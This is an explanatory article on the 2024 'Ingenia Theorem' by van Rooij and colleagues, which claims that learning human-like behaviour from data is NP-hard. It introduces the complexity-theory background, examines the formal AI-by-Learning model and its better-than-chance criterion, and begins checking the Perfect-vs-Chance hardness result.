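# The 2024 proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is NP-hard

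## What the paper claims and the ideas needed to judge it

The Ingenia Theorem is a result about machine learning from human behaviour. It belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. Suppose an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in various situations, and wants a program that responds as people would. According to the theorem, no feasible procedure can find such a program, even if the program need only do slightly better than random guessing and the procedure is allowed to fail often. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich published the theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They conclude that machine learning is not a practical route to artificial general intelligence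 (AGI), by which they mean a system with the range of a human mind. A chess program lacks that range because it can only play chess, while a person can also work out why an opponent stormed out and write about it in a novel.

The six authors work in cognitive science, linguistics, psychology, logic, computer science and philosophy, at institutions in the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Britain and Canada. They posted a first version on PsyArXiv, a preprint server for psychology, in 2023. Baldur Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, quoted it on 23 August in a note with the same title. In February 2024 the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) summarised the result in one sentence: without additional assumptions about the class of models, learning even an approximate model of human cognition from example data is NP-hard (a technical grade of difficulty). Van Rooij and colleagues published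 the peer-reviewed article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, online on 27 September 2024 and in the December issue.

The paper disputes the claim that AGI is inevitable and near. Its authors attribute this claim to AI companies and to researchers who see machine learning as the best route to AGI. They trace it to a faulty inference that because human thought may be a form of computation, engineers will soon reproduce it. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also criticises firms for constantly promising AGI within months or weeks.

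Van Rooij and colleagues assert instead that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". The paper centres on this sentence, which, together with the conclusions they draw from it, combines four separate claims.

1. A theorem. A certain mathematical problem, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, has no tractable solution. It is a problem about strings of bits, probabilities and programs of limited size.
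2. An application to human behaviour. AI-by-Learning is a simplified and generous model of what engineers do when they train a system on human data, so the real task is at least as hard.
3. A forecast. Any AI system that engineers produce "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of such a mind. At best it will be a decoy.
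4. A lesson for cognitive science. Researchers should keep computation as a tool for building theories and stop treating engineered systems as stand-ins for minds. The authors reject "makeism", their word for the view that building cognition is possible and is enough to explain it.

The theorem could be correct and still describe human behaviour poorly. Even if it describes behaviour well, it may not settle what will happen in the next few decades. A cognitive scientist might also accept or reject the paper's lesson for reasons unrelated to computational complexity. Each claim therefore needs to be examined separately, in the order listed. All of them use a few ideas from computer science.

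### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by the number of elementary steps a computer needs to solve it, and above all by how fast that number grows with the length of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (give or take a constant factor). Growth is exponential if n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the difference looks like this:

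| Input length n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer barely helps with the right-hand column, because each extra bit of input doubles the work. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle inputs only about ten bits longer in the same time.

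By convention, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a polynomial number of steps, and intractable if no method does. This convention is rough, because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n is polynomial but too slow to be useful. Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, that the definition doesn't limit the size of the exponent.

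### Satisfiability, and the class NP

Consider the formula

(a or b or not-c) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c),

in which each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes: let a and c be true and b false. Anyone can confirm this by reading through the three brackets once. Finding a suitable choice can be much harder than confirming it. The blunt method tries every combination, of which three letters allow eight and 300 letters allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist and often do well, but nobody has found one that takes only polynomially many steps on every formula.

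NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence (here, the choice of true and false) that a computer can check in polynomial time. The abbreviation stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses the right evidence and then checks it. Mole compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP.

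### Proof by reduction, and what NP-hard means

A program that solves satisfiability can also determine whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, if the map is first translated into a formula. Each country gets three letters, such as "Belgium is red", "Belgium is green" and "Belgium is blue", and one bracket requiring at least one of them to be true. Each border gets three brackets, one for each colour, such as (not-"Belgium is red" or not-"France is red"). The formula can be satisfied exactly when a proper colouring of the map exists. A map with 50 countries and 100 borders becomes a formula with 150 letters and 350 brackets, which a computer can produce almost instantly.

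This is a reduction from map colouring to satisfiability. It proves that satisfiability is at least as hard as map colouring, because any fast solver for formulas would give a fast solver for maps. It does not prove the reverse. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to show that a fast solver for it would give a fast solver for an old problem already known to be hard. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem has this form. Van Rooij and colleagues suppose that a fast learner exists and use it to solve an older problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness they take from work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

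In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered problems in NP, such as satisfiability, to which every problem in NP can be reduced. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, whether or not it is in NP itself. A polynomial-time method for a single NP-hard problem would therefore solve all of NP in polynomial time, including map colouring, planning routes through a subway network and many other tasks for which decades of effort have produced no such method.

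That record is the main reason to think that no such method exists, but it is not a proof. Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in the field. When complexity theorists call an NP-hard problem intractable, they are assuming that P ≠ NP, which most of them believe but nobody has proved.

### Problems, instances and the worst case

Satisfiability is a problem, and the formula with three brackets is one instance of it. A single instance has no growth rate, so ratings such as "NP-hard" apply to problems, which are infinite collections of instances. Individual members of a hard collection can be easy, and so can whole families of them. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a critical reply to the paper, gives the standard example. If every bracket of a formula has only two entries, satisfiability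 is tractable, because in a bracket such as (a or b), making one entry false forces the other to be true. A computer can follow the chain of forced choices and check whether it leads to a contradiction. With three entries to a bracket, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply.

Instances of a problem differ greatly in difficulty, so rating the problem as a whole requires a rule for combining them. The usual rule is to take the worst case. A method's running time at input length n is then the longest time it takes on any input of that length. Theorists use the worst case because success on a few chosen instances reveals little about the problem itself. Somebody could solve those instances in advance and store the answers in a table, which would make any problem look easy.

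The drawback of the rule is that a worst case may be nothing like an ordinary one. Mole illustrates this with Tetris, the game of falling blocks. Researchers have proved that certain questions about how many lines a player can complete with a given sequence of blocks are NP-hard. They did this by translating hard logic problems into block sequences, so those sequences are hard by design. The proof doesn't show how well a player or a program could do with the random sequences of an actual game.

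### Randomised algorithms and the class BPP

Some algorithms make random choices. Suppose we want to know whether two long algebraic expressions, full of nested brackets, are equal for all values of their variables. Multiplying everything out can take exponentially many steps. Substituting random numbers and comparing the results is far quicker. If the results differ, the expressions differ. Two different expressions of degree d can still give the same result by chance, but if each number is chosen at random from 100 × d possibilities, the probability of this is at most 1 in 100. After three independent trials, the probability of wrongly concluding that they are equal is at most one in a million.

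BPP, short for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time", is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some coin-tossing algorithm runs in polynomial time and gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. With 300 independent runs, the majority is wrong less than once in ten million times. The probability comes entirely from the coin tosses, and the algorithm must reach two thirds on every input, so BPP is a worst-case notion.

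The proof involves coin tosses because a learner works from random samples and may be unlucky with them. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore use their supposed fast learner to build a BPP algorithm, which can toss coins. This yields a contradiction only if no such algorithm can solve the old problem efficiently, so the proof requires the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. That assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and is also widely believed but unproven.

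### Learning from samples

In machine learning theory, a learner receives pairs of inputs and outputs that a source produces at random, and must return a program that predicts the outputs for new inputs from the same source. Here, the inputs are situations and the outputs are how people behave in them.

In a toy version, the inputs are strings of ten bits and the output is a single bit. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules that assign an output to each. After 50 different examples, 2⁹⁷⁴ rules still fit, and for any new input half of them predict 0 and half predict 1, so the examples alone don't help the learner predict unseen cases. If the learner can assume that the rule merely copies one of the ten bits, there are only ten candidates. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so a handful of examples is usually enough to find the right one.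 Every learning method has some preference of this sort, called its inductive bias. AI-by-Learning includes a mild one, a cap on the length of the program.

Learning requires enough samples and enough computation to find a program that fits them. Suppose the program may be at most 1,000 bits long and some program within that limit predicts perfectly. A standard calculation shows that about 7,000 random samples are enough to give 99 per cent confidence that every program within the limit that fits them all will err on fewer than a tenth of fresh inputs. But the learner still has to find such a program among about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. This closely resembles satisfiability, because a proposed program that runs fast is easy to check against the samples, and the difficulty is in finding it.

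Each instance of a learning problem consists of a source of examples and a limit on program size. A learner solves the problem in the worst-case sense if it succeeds on every source that the problem's definition allows.

### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

A procedure can solve a problem in principle but take too long to use in practice. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this distinction with a binary number of 60 digits, which fits on one line of a page but is larger than the age of the universe in seconds. One can find a factor of a number by dividing it by every smaller number in turn. This always gives the right answer after finitely many steps, but no foreseeable computer could finish it for a number of 400 decimal digits. Euclid's method can determine whether two numbers of that size have a common factor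 in at most about 2,000 divisions. Both tasks are computable, but only the second is feasible by these methods.

The theorems concern an idealised computer, the Turing machine, so applying such counts to real hardware requires a further premise. Mole gives this premise as the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, that no physical system on a human scale has an exponential speed advantage over a Turing machine. The thesis is a claim about the physical world, and quantum computers are the only likely source of exceptions.

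The argument of van Rooij and colleagues depends on this gap between the computable and the feasible, which they introduce with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They grant for the sake of argument that minds are computational, and they give their fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, flawless data and the free use of any learning method, present or future. Their scenario therefore assumes that a program that behaves as people do exists, and the theorem concerns how hard it is to find one.

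## Reading the formal model of learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build AGI by machine learning and can collect pairs of situation and behaviour for as long as she likes. They first state her task informally: given a way to sample from a distribution D of human behaviour, find an algorithm that behaves approximately like D, "for some meaning of 'approximate'". Their formal model then makes each part of that statement precise enough for a proof.

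Dr. Ingenia's forerunner is Dr. Conjectura, a fictional cognitive scientist in an earlier paper by Patricia Rich and others. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) explains that Dr. Conjectura has to infer the processes behind observed behaviour, and that the candidate explanations also come from a formal language with a limit on length. Dr. Ingenia only needs a program that behaves well enough, even if it doesn't explain anything.

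### Situations, behaviours and samples

In the model, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. Any digital record is already a string of bits, so the model can use this format without loss of generality. The paper's example pairs a 15-bit situation with a 9-bit behaviour, enough to distinguish 32,768 situations and 512 behaviours. Real situations need far longer strings. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 16,000 bits.

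In a small example of the model, situations and behaviours are each two bits long. The first bit of a situation records whether someone has just greeted you and the second whether it is night, with 1 meaning yes. The four behaviours are silence (00), "good morning" (01), "good evening" (10) and asking a question (11). Asking a question is acceptable in all four situations, and each situation has exactly one other acceptable behaviour.

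| Situation s | What it stands for | Acceptable behaviours B_s |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | no greeting, day | silence, question |
| 01 | no greeting, night | silence, question |
| 10 | greeting, day | "good morning", question |
| 11 | greeting, night | "good evening", question |

B is the set of all four behaviours, and each entry in the right-hand column is a set B_s. Each B_s must be smaller than B, so that at least one behaviour is wrong in every situation. Otherwise there would be nothing to learn. The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that B is finite and that every situation has the same number of acceptable behaviours, which is two out of four in the greeting example.

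The distribution D determines how often each situation arises and how people respond to it. Suppose the four situations are equally common, and people ask a question one time in ten and show the other acceptable behaviour the rest of the time. A sample from D then has a 22.5 per cent probability (1/4 × 9/10) of being (10, 01), a greeting by day answered with "good morning". It has a 2.5 per cent probability of being (10, 11), the same greeting answered with a question. The pair (10, 00) never occurs, because nobody in this example ignores a greeting. The paper describes B_s in words, as the behaviours that humans may display in s, or that are possible for s in D. The natural reading is that b belongs to B_s if (s, b) has a probability above zero.

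Dr. Ingenia sees only pairs, not the sets B_s. Each pair shows that one behaviour is acceptable in one situation, but not which others are. This hardly matters in the greeting case, since 200 samples will very probably include all eight acceptable pairs. But when situations are 16,000 bits long, she may never see the same situation twice. If her program asks a question where the recorded person said "good morning", she cannot tell from that pair alone whether the program has made a mistake.

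### The programs she may choose from

Dr. Ingenia writes her candidate programs in a specification language, which works like a programming language but can express only the class of algorithms that she considers suitable for the job. She might choose a language for artificial neural networks. In the model, the language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines.

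All three can handle the greeting case. A logical circuit computes its output with gates for "and", "or" and "not". Let the first output bit be "greeted and night" and the second "greeted and not night". The circuit then answers a greeting with "good morning" by day and "good evening" by night, and stays silent if nobody has spoken. A feedforward neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Two units can compute the same output bits as the circuit. One switches on if greeted + night is at least 2, and the other if greeted − night is at least 1. A finite-state machine reads the bits one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. After the first bit it is in the state "greeted" or "not greeted", and the second bit then determines the response.

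The minimum requirement is meant to exclude trivial classes of algorithm that have no chance of capturing human cognition. The authors think a stronger requirement would be justified, namely that the language can express every computable function, because people can in principle produce infinitely many different thoughts and sentences and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. The authors nevertheless use the modest requirement, which extends their claim to weaker languages.

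They also allow, but do not require, every program in the language to run in polynomial time. If the language contained programs that take 2ⁿ steps to respond to a situation of n bits, Dr. Ingenia might fail only because she could not run her candidates long enough to see what they do, and a proof of intractability would show little about learning. If every program responds in polynomial time, running one is feasible and the hardness must lie in finding a good one. Allowing this restriction also makes the result compatible with the view, which van Rooij has defended elsewhere, that all human cognitive computations are tractable, since a mind that computes quickly could still be hard to find from samples of its behaviour.

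The last restriction is K, the maximum length of the program in bits. The authors interpret it as the computer memory Dr. Ingenia has for storing a program. They note that AI models can be very large and cite a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. At 32 bits each, 50 million parameters take up 1.6 billion bits. If she buys more memory, she faces the same problem with a larger limit K′. In the authors' view, engineers who expect machine learning to lead to AGI are assuming that their approach will keep working as the limit grows.

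A limit on length prevents a program from listing the right response to every situation. Such a list needs m bits per situation, so the greeting example, with four situations and two-bit behaviours, takes eight bits. With 100-bit situations and one-bit behaviours, the list takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits, far more than any memory could hold. Under a realistic limit, a program has to use patterns that many situations share, as the circuit does when it treats both situations without a greeting alike.

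### AI-by-Learning in full

With these parts in place, the formal problem reads as follows.

*Given:* an integer K, and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program in the specification language, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n), over the randomness in the sampling, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n), where s is a fresh situation of n bits drawn from D.

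A(s) is the behaviour that the program produces in situation s, and the symbol ∈ means "is a member of". The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a human might do in a new situation. The fraction on the right is the chance level, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must exceed it. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), because she may draw unlucky samples, so many of her attempts may return a useless program. Both δ and ε can be any non-negligible functions. A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed d, f(n) is at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough.

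The definition sets no limit on the number of samples, but a tractable learner can use only polynomially many, because reading each one takes at least one step. Even with unlimited data, the learner may therefore be unable to read a complete record of human behaviour.

The greeting case, with K = 100, and the case of page-long situations, with K = 1.6 billion, are both instances of this problem. The theorem concerns what happens across all instances as n grows.

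### What the engineer gets for free

The proof idealises Dr. Ingenia's circumstances to establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

The hypothetical engineer in the model has perfect data, with no measurement errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Real engineers mostly train on text and images from the internet, stripped of their context. They often don't know who produced a given piece of data or exactly which situation prompted it. They also have to decide where one behaviour ends and the next begins, and how to interpret it. Leaving out these problems is meant to isolate the hardness of the learning problem itself, so that the result can't be attributed to poor data or overcome with better data.

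She may also use any method at no cost, including ones not yet invented. The proof has to cover every possible method because it is meant to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable if machine learning continues to progress. Showing that present-day neural networks have weaknesses would not refute that claim, since a better method might come along next year.

In the paper's story, Dr. Ingenia may use any means at all, but the formal problem gives her only K and a way of sampling. She cannot choose a situation and ask what a person would do in it, as an experimental psychologist can. Being able to choose can make a large difference. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that finite-state machines can be learned in polynomial time when the learner can choose which inputs to ask about and can also test its hypotheses. The same task is intractable from random examples alone, under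 standard cryptographic assumptions.

Finally, Dr. Ingenia has a guarantee that a good program exists. This follows from computationalism, which the authors grant for the sake of argument so that their result does not depend on minds being beyond computation. If cognition is a form of computation, then some computational process generates the behaviour in D, whether it is one person's mind or the minds of a finite group. That process is itself an algorithm that behaves as people do. Many other algorithms may work quite differently and still behave similarly enough.

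The formal statement does not contain this guarantee. Computationalism implies that a suitable program of some length exists, but not that one exists with at most K bits in the language she has chosen. If K is too small, no program meets the condition, and every learner fails however much computing time it has. The guarantee must therefore mean that a good program exists within the limit, and the definition has to be read with that condition added.

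### What the model leaves out

A lower bound of this kind is valid only if the idealised task is no harder than the real one. Guerzhoy objects that the formal model makes the task easier in some ways, without a proof that it does not make it harder in others. Whether an omission from the model threatens the bound therefore depends on whether it makes the task easier or harder.

The model can represent a conversation's history only inside the string s. In the greeting case, no bit records whether you have already said "good morning" to the same person, although a second "good morning" a minute later would be odd. A longer s can fix this. A conversation of 50 messages with 200 characters each fits into 80,000 bits, and each reply then becomes a separate sample. But the program's own replies never affect the situations it meets, because those always come from D. In a real conversation, one strange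 remark can lead to exchanges unlike anything in the human record, for which the program has had no examples. Dr. Ingenia's task is easier because the model leaves this out and doesn't require the program to remain the same person throughout. If D combines the behaviour of many people, the program may respond like one of them now and like another a moment later.

The success condition also ignores how often people produce each behaviour, because the set B_s specifies only which behaviours count. In the greeting example, people answer a daytime greeting with a question one time in ten, but for the program a question counts just as much as "good morning". It would still count if people asked one only once in a million times. The informal problem was to find an algorithm that behaves approximately like D, which includes these frequencies. The formal version leaves them out, which again lowers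 the standard the program has to meet.

The third omission concerns D itself. The word "human" appears in the paper's explanation of D and B_s, but nothing in the formal definition corresponds to it. The definition would apply unchanged if the two bits of the greeting case recorded whether a valve is open and whether a tank is full, and the four behaviours were settings of a pump. Guerzhoy points out that the only mathematical condition on D is that it be samplable, meaning that a polynomial-time program can draw samples from it. This omission could make the task harder, because a method that solves AI-by-Learning has to succeed on every samplable source for which a good program exists, while a method built only for human behaviour can use whatever regularities that behaviour has.

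## Testing the better-than-chance criterion

A learner that solves AI-by-Learning must cope with every samplable source for which a good program exists, but on each source it needs to achieve very little. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call the requirement "an extremely low bar". With probability at least δ(n), the program that the learner returns must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

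### The condition in numbers

We can call the probability on the left the program's score. The chance level on the right is the score a program would get by choosing uniformly at random from all strings of m bits.

Suppose n is 1,000, which is enough for a message of 125 characters, and δ and ε are both 1/n. The learner may then fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts. When it succeeds, its program only has to beat blind guessing by a tenth of a percentage point.

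The margin could be even smaller. At n = 1,000, 1/n² is one in a million and 1/n³ is one in a billion, and both functions are non-negligible. The function 1/2ⁿ is negligible because, for any fixed d, it falls below 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. At n = 1,000 it is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The difference is hard to see when n is small. At n = 10, 1/n³ is 1/1,000 and 1/2ⁿ is 1/1,024.

Theorists draw the line there because repetition can make up for a low success rate, provided it is non-negligible. A learner that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 5,000. If each situation has only one acceptable behaviour, a test on fresh samples can then identify the good program. The repetition and testing multiply the running time by a polynomial factor, whereas a success rate of 1/2ⁿ would require about 2ⁿ attempts.

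The ratio |B_s| / |B| stands outside the probability, so it must have the same value in every situation. The assumption that every B_s has the same size guarantees this. In real situations, the number of acceptable answers varies widely, from few for "What is 7 times 8?" to many for "Tell me a story". But the assumption does little harm, because an average could replace the fixed ratio. If a third behaviour became acceptable for a greeting at night, the chance level would be 3/4 in that situation and 2/4 in the other three, and a blind guesser would score the average, 9/16.

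### Why the authors set the bar so low

Van Rooij and colleagues want a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI, and a proof of hardness is stronger the less the learner has to achieve. If no feasible method can reliably produce programs that meet a threshold below 99 per cent, none can reliably produce programs that score 99 per cent, since those would meet the lower threshold too. A proof of hardness only for 99 per cent would leave open whether a feasible method could reach 90 per cent.

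Doing slightly better than chance on every source is also a much stronger requirement than it sounds. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), the computer scientist Robert Schapire considered rules with a yes-or-no output. He showed how to turn any method that predicts slightly better than chance, whatever the distribution of inputs, into one that is almost always right. His construction runs the method repeatedly, each time on samples with a larger share of the cases that earlier programs got wrong, and combines the resulting programs by majority vote. The combined program may exceed the size limit K, so the construction does not transfer directly to AI-by-Learning.

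### A stock reply that passes

In the greeting example, two of the four behaviours are acceptable in each situation, so the chance level is 1/2. A program that always asks a question gets a perfect score of 1 without reading its input, because a question is acceptable in all four situations. A program that is always silent scores 1/2 and fails, since it has no margin over chance. One that always replies "good morning" scores 1/4.

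The criterion becomes easier to meet when behaviours are longer, so this result doesn't depend on the example being small or on one behaviour suiting every situation. Let a behaviour be a string of m = 100 bits, which has room for the twelve characters of "I don't know" at eight bits each. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If 1,000 are acceptable in each situation, the chance level is about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1/n, the program needs a score of 0.001, nearly all of which comes from ε. A program that always replies "I don't know" scores 0.01, ten times what it needs, if the reply is acceptable in just 1 per cent of situations.

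One per cent is a cautious figure, since people can say "I don't know" in response to most questions.

Dr. Ingenia can return this program without drawing any samples and succeed with probability 1. If she has no reply in mind, she can find one by counting. Suppose some behaviour makes up 1 in 500 responses. It must be acceptable in at least 1 in 500 situations, because every recorded response was acceptable in the situation where it occurred. In 100,000 samples, it will appear about 200 times. A program that always returns the most common behaviour in the sample will therefore very probably pass.

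The theorem concerns growing n, so the stock reply has to keep meeting the criterion as situations get longer. It will do so for a small enough margin if the share of situations in which it is acceptable never falls below 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This is a mild empirical assumption. Someone who has just heard a long story can still say "I don't know" when asked about it, and there is no obvious reason for the share to shrink exponentially.

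The definition allows any non-negligible margin ε, including a constant such as one half. A reply that is acceptable in 1 per cent of situations would fall far short of a margin that large. But the bar would then no longer be extremely low, and the authors could not say that even a slight improvement on chance is out of reach.

All of this follows from the definition alone. Guerzhoy, whose critique concentrates on the distribution D, does not discuss stock replies.

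The example does not refute the theorem, because a learner that always returns "I don't know" fails on many other sources that the definition allows. Suppose a behaviour is a single bit and each situation has one acceptable behaviour, which is 0 in half of the situations and 1 in the other half. Every constant program then scores 1/2, the same as a blind guess. To reach 50.1 per cent, a program has to use some real connection between situations and behaviours. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses sources with only two possible behaviours, for which scoring slightly above chance is a serious requirement.

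So the low bar strengthens the claim that no feasible learner can handle every source, but it may make the task easy for human behaviour. If it does, the lower bound is trivial for the human case, since it shows only that building a convincing imitation of a person is at least as hard as returning a stock reply. Schapire's construction doesn't help, because the stock reply scores zero once the samples come only from situations in which "I don't know" is unacceptable, and the construction then has no advantage to build on.

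In applying the theorem, the authors write that the AI systems engineers build in practice fail to meet even this low standard. This claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that a fixed reply can meet the standard.

### Whether the exclusion of trivial algorithms helps

Van Rooij and colleagues exclude "classes of trivial algorithms" from their model, but this exclusion only sets a minimum for what the specification language can express. A language that meets the minimum can still contain trivial programs, such as one that always gives the stock reply. A logical circuit can output fixed bits whatever its inputs. A neural network does the same if all its weights are zero and its thresholds determine which output units switch on. A finite-state machine can give the same response from every state. Such a program needs about 100 bits for the reply and a little more for the instruction to return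 it, so it also fits within any realistic size limit.

Dr. Ingenia could get around a rule that bans constant programs by submitting a program that replies "I don't know" unless all 1,000 bits of the situation are zero. This program would score almost the same as one that always replies "I don't know".

A better repair would be to require a program to improve on the score of the best fixed reply rather than on chance. Even this would be fairly easy to meet. Suppose that half a per cent of situations are messages containing the word "thanks", and that "I don't know" is unacceptable in all of them. A program that answers these messages with "No problem" and everything else with "I don't know" scores 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, an improvement of five times the required margin. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked in much the same way, matching keywords and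 falling back on phrases such as "Please go on" when it found none. The underlying weakness is that the margin is small enough for one simple pattern to cover it.

### Other meanings of "human-like"

Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof first requires a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour. His main concern is that D lacks a mathematical description. The stock reply shows that even a perfect description of D would not settle how closely a program has to resemble it.

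One stricter standard is that a program should show each behaviour as often as people do. In the greeting example, it would have to ask a question one time in ten. The overlap between a program and people in a given situation is the sum, over all behaviours, of the smaller of the program's probability and the human one. This is then averaged over the four situations, and an average of 100 per cent means that the frequencies match exactly.

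| What the program does | Score on the criterion | Overlap with human frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks a question | 100% | 10% |
| Greets people who greet it, otherwise stays silent | 100% | 90% |
| Is always silent | 50% | 45% |
| Guesses blindly | 50% | 35% |

The first two programs both get a perfect score, although one resembles people far more closely than the other. By overlap, even blind guessing is closer to human behaviour than always asking a question. Only acceptable behaviours contribute to the overlap, so a program's overlap can never exceed its score, and a program that closely matches human frequencies will also do well on the criterion. If the hardness result is correct, it therefore also applies to the stricter standard, and no feasible learner could closely match the frequencies of every permitted source.

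A second standard is that a judge should be unable to tell the program from a person, as in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) describes a demanding version for language, in which people must be unable to distinguish the system's output from human writing in any context, including live conversation, and the judges include experts who check its knowledge and reasoning. He offers this as one possible meaning of "human-level language generation", but says that the concept is inherently difficult to formalise and that not all sceptics would accept this definition.

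In the greeting example, a judge who knows how often people give each response could be shown one response that is equally likely to come from a person or from the program that always asks a question. If the judge answers "program" whenever the response is a question and "person" otherwise, the judge will be right 95 per cent of the time. Seeing several responses makes the task easier, since a person asks three questions in a row only once in 1,000 times if each choice is independent. Against the program that returns greetings, the best possible judge is right only 55 per cent of the time after one response. For a judge with this much knowledge, a program is indistinguishable from people exactly when its frequencies match theirs. Real judges know less, so they will miss some differences.

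Turing's test and the better-than-chance criterion both accept many different responses to the same situation, so a program need not copy a particular person's words. But a judge may need only one absurd reply to recognise a machine, while the criterion allows a program to respond absurdly in 99 per cent of situations. A judge can also choose the questions. In AI-by-Learning the situations always come from D, so nobody can choose ones where the stock reply is useless.

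Cognitive scientists often want a program to make the same mistakes as people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines human-like behaviour to include people's patterns of error, their uncertainty and the variation between them. It distinguishes this from human-level performance, which means doing a task as well as people do. A system that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods people don't use is human-level but may not be human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues group the two as "human(-like or -level)" and use a single criterion for both.

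In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Both answers belong to B_s because people give both, so a program passes whether it always gives the right answer or always gives the common wrong one. To find out whether a program makes human mistakes, one would have to compare how often it and people go wrong on many different puzzles.

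The experiment by Ying and colleagues shows how far human behaviour can differ from an answer key. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 paid online participants. The participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100 and stated how confident they were. On average, their judgements agreed with the benchmark's answer in only 69.7 per cent of trials. For recognising supportive language, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, for example, but participants gave it an average supportiveness rating of 69, with a wide spread.

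A system that always gave the official answer would get full marks on these benchmarks but would not behave like the participants. AI-by-Learning is closer than the benchmarks to what Ying and colleagues recommend, because B_s comes from what people do, including their mistakes. But it treats disagreement crudely. If the only possible answers are "supportive" and "unsupportive", and some people choose each, then B_s contains every behaviour in B, which is not allowed in the formal model.

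These standards all concern behaviour, so a program could meet any of them without working as a human mind does. Ying and colleagues point out that a system might reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. They also cite the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument that human-like output is possible without genuine cognitive processing. AI-by-Learning restricts a program's inner workings only through the choice of language and the limit on length.

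## Checking the hardness result on which the proof rests

The Ingenia Theorem takes its hardness from a problem about predicting a single bit, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. They describe it as "somewhat unnatural", with no special connection to human cognition. An instance consists of a number k and a way of sampling from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is one bit. Whoever poses the problem guarantees that one of these statements is true:

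- Perfect: some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x with probability 1.
- Chance: no program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)).

The task is to determine which statement is true. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and γ is 1/2, the margin over 1/2 is about 3 in ten billion, and for every γ it is negligible in the sense used earlier. A program that always outputs the more common bit scores at least 1/2, so in the chance case short programs can do almost no better than one that always gives the same output.

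Theorists call this a promise problem because one of the two statements is guaranteed to be true. If the best program of size k predicts y 80 per cent of the time, neither statement is true, so the source falls outside the problem and a solver may give any answer. A promise can only make a problem easier, because it leaves fewer cases for a solver to get right.

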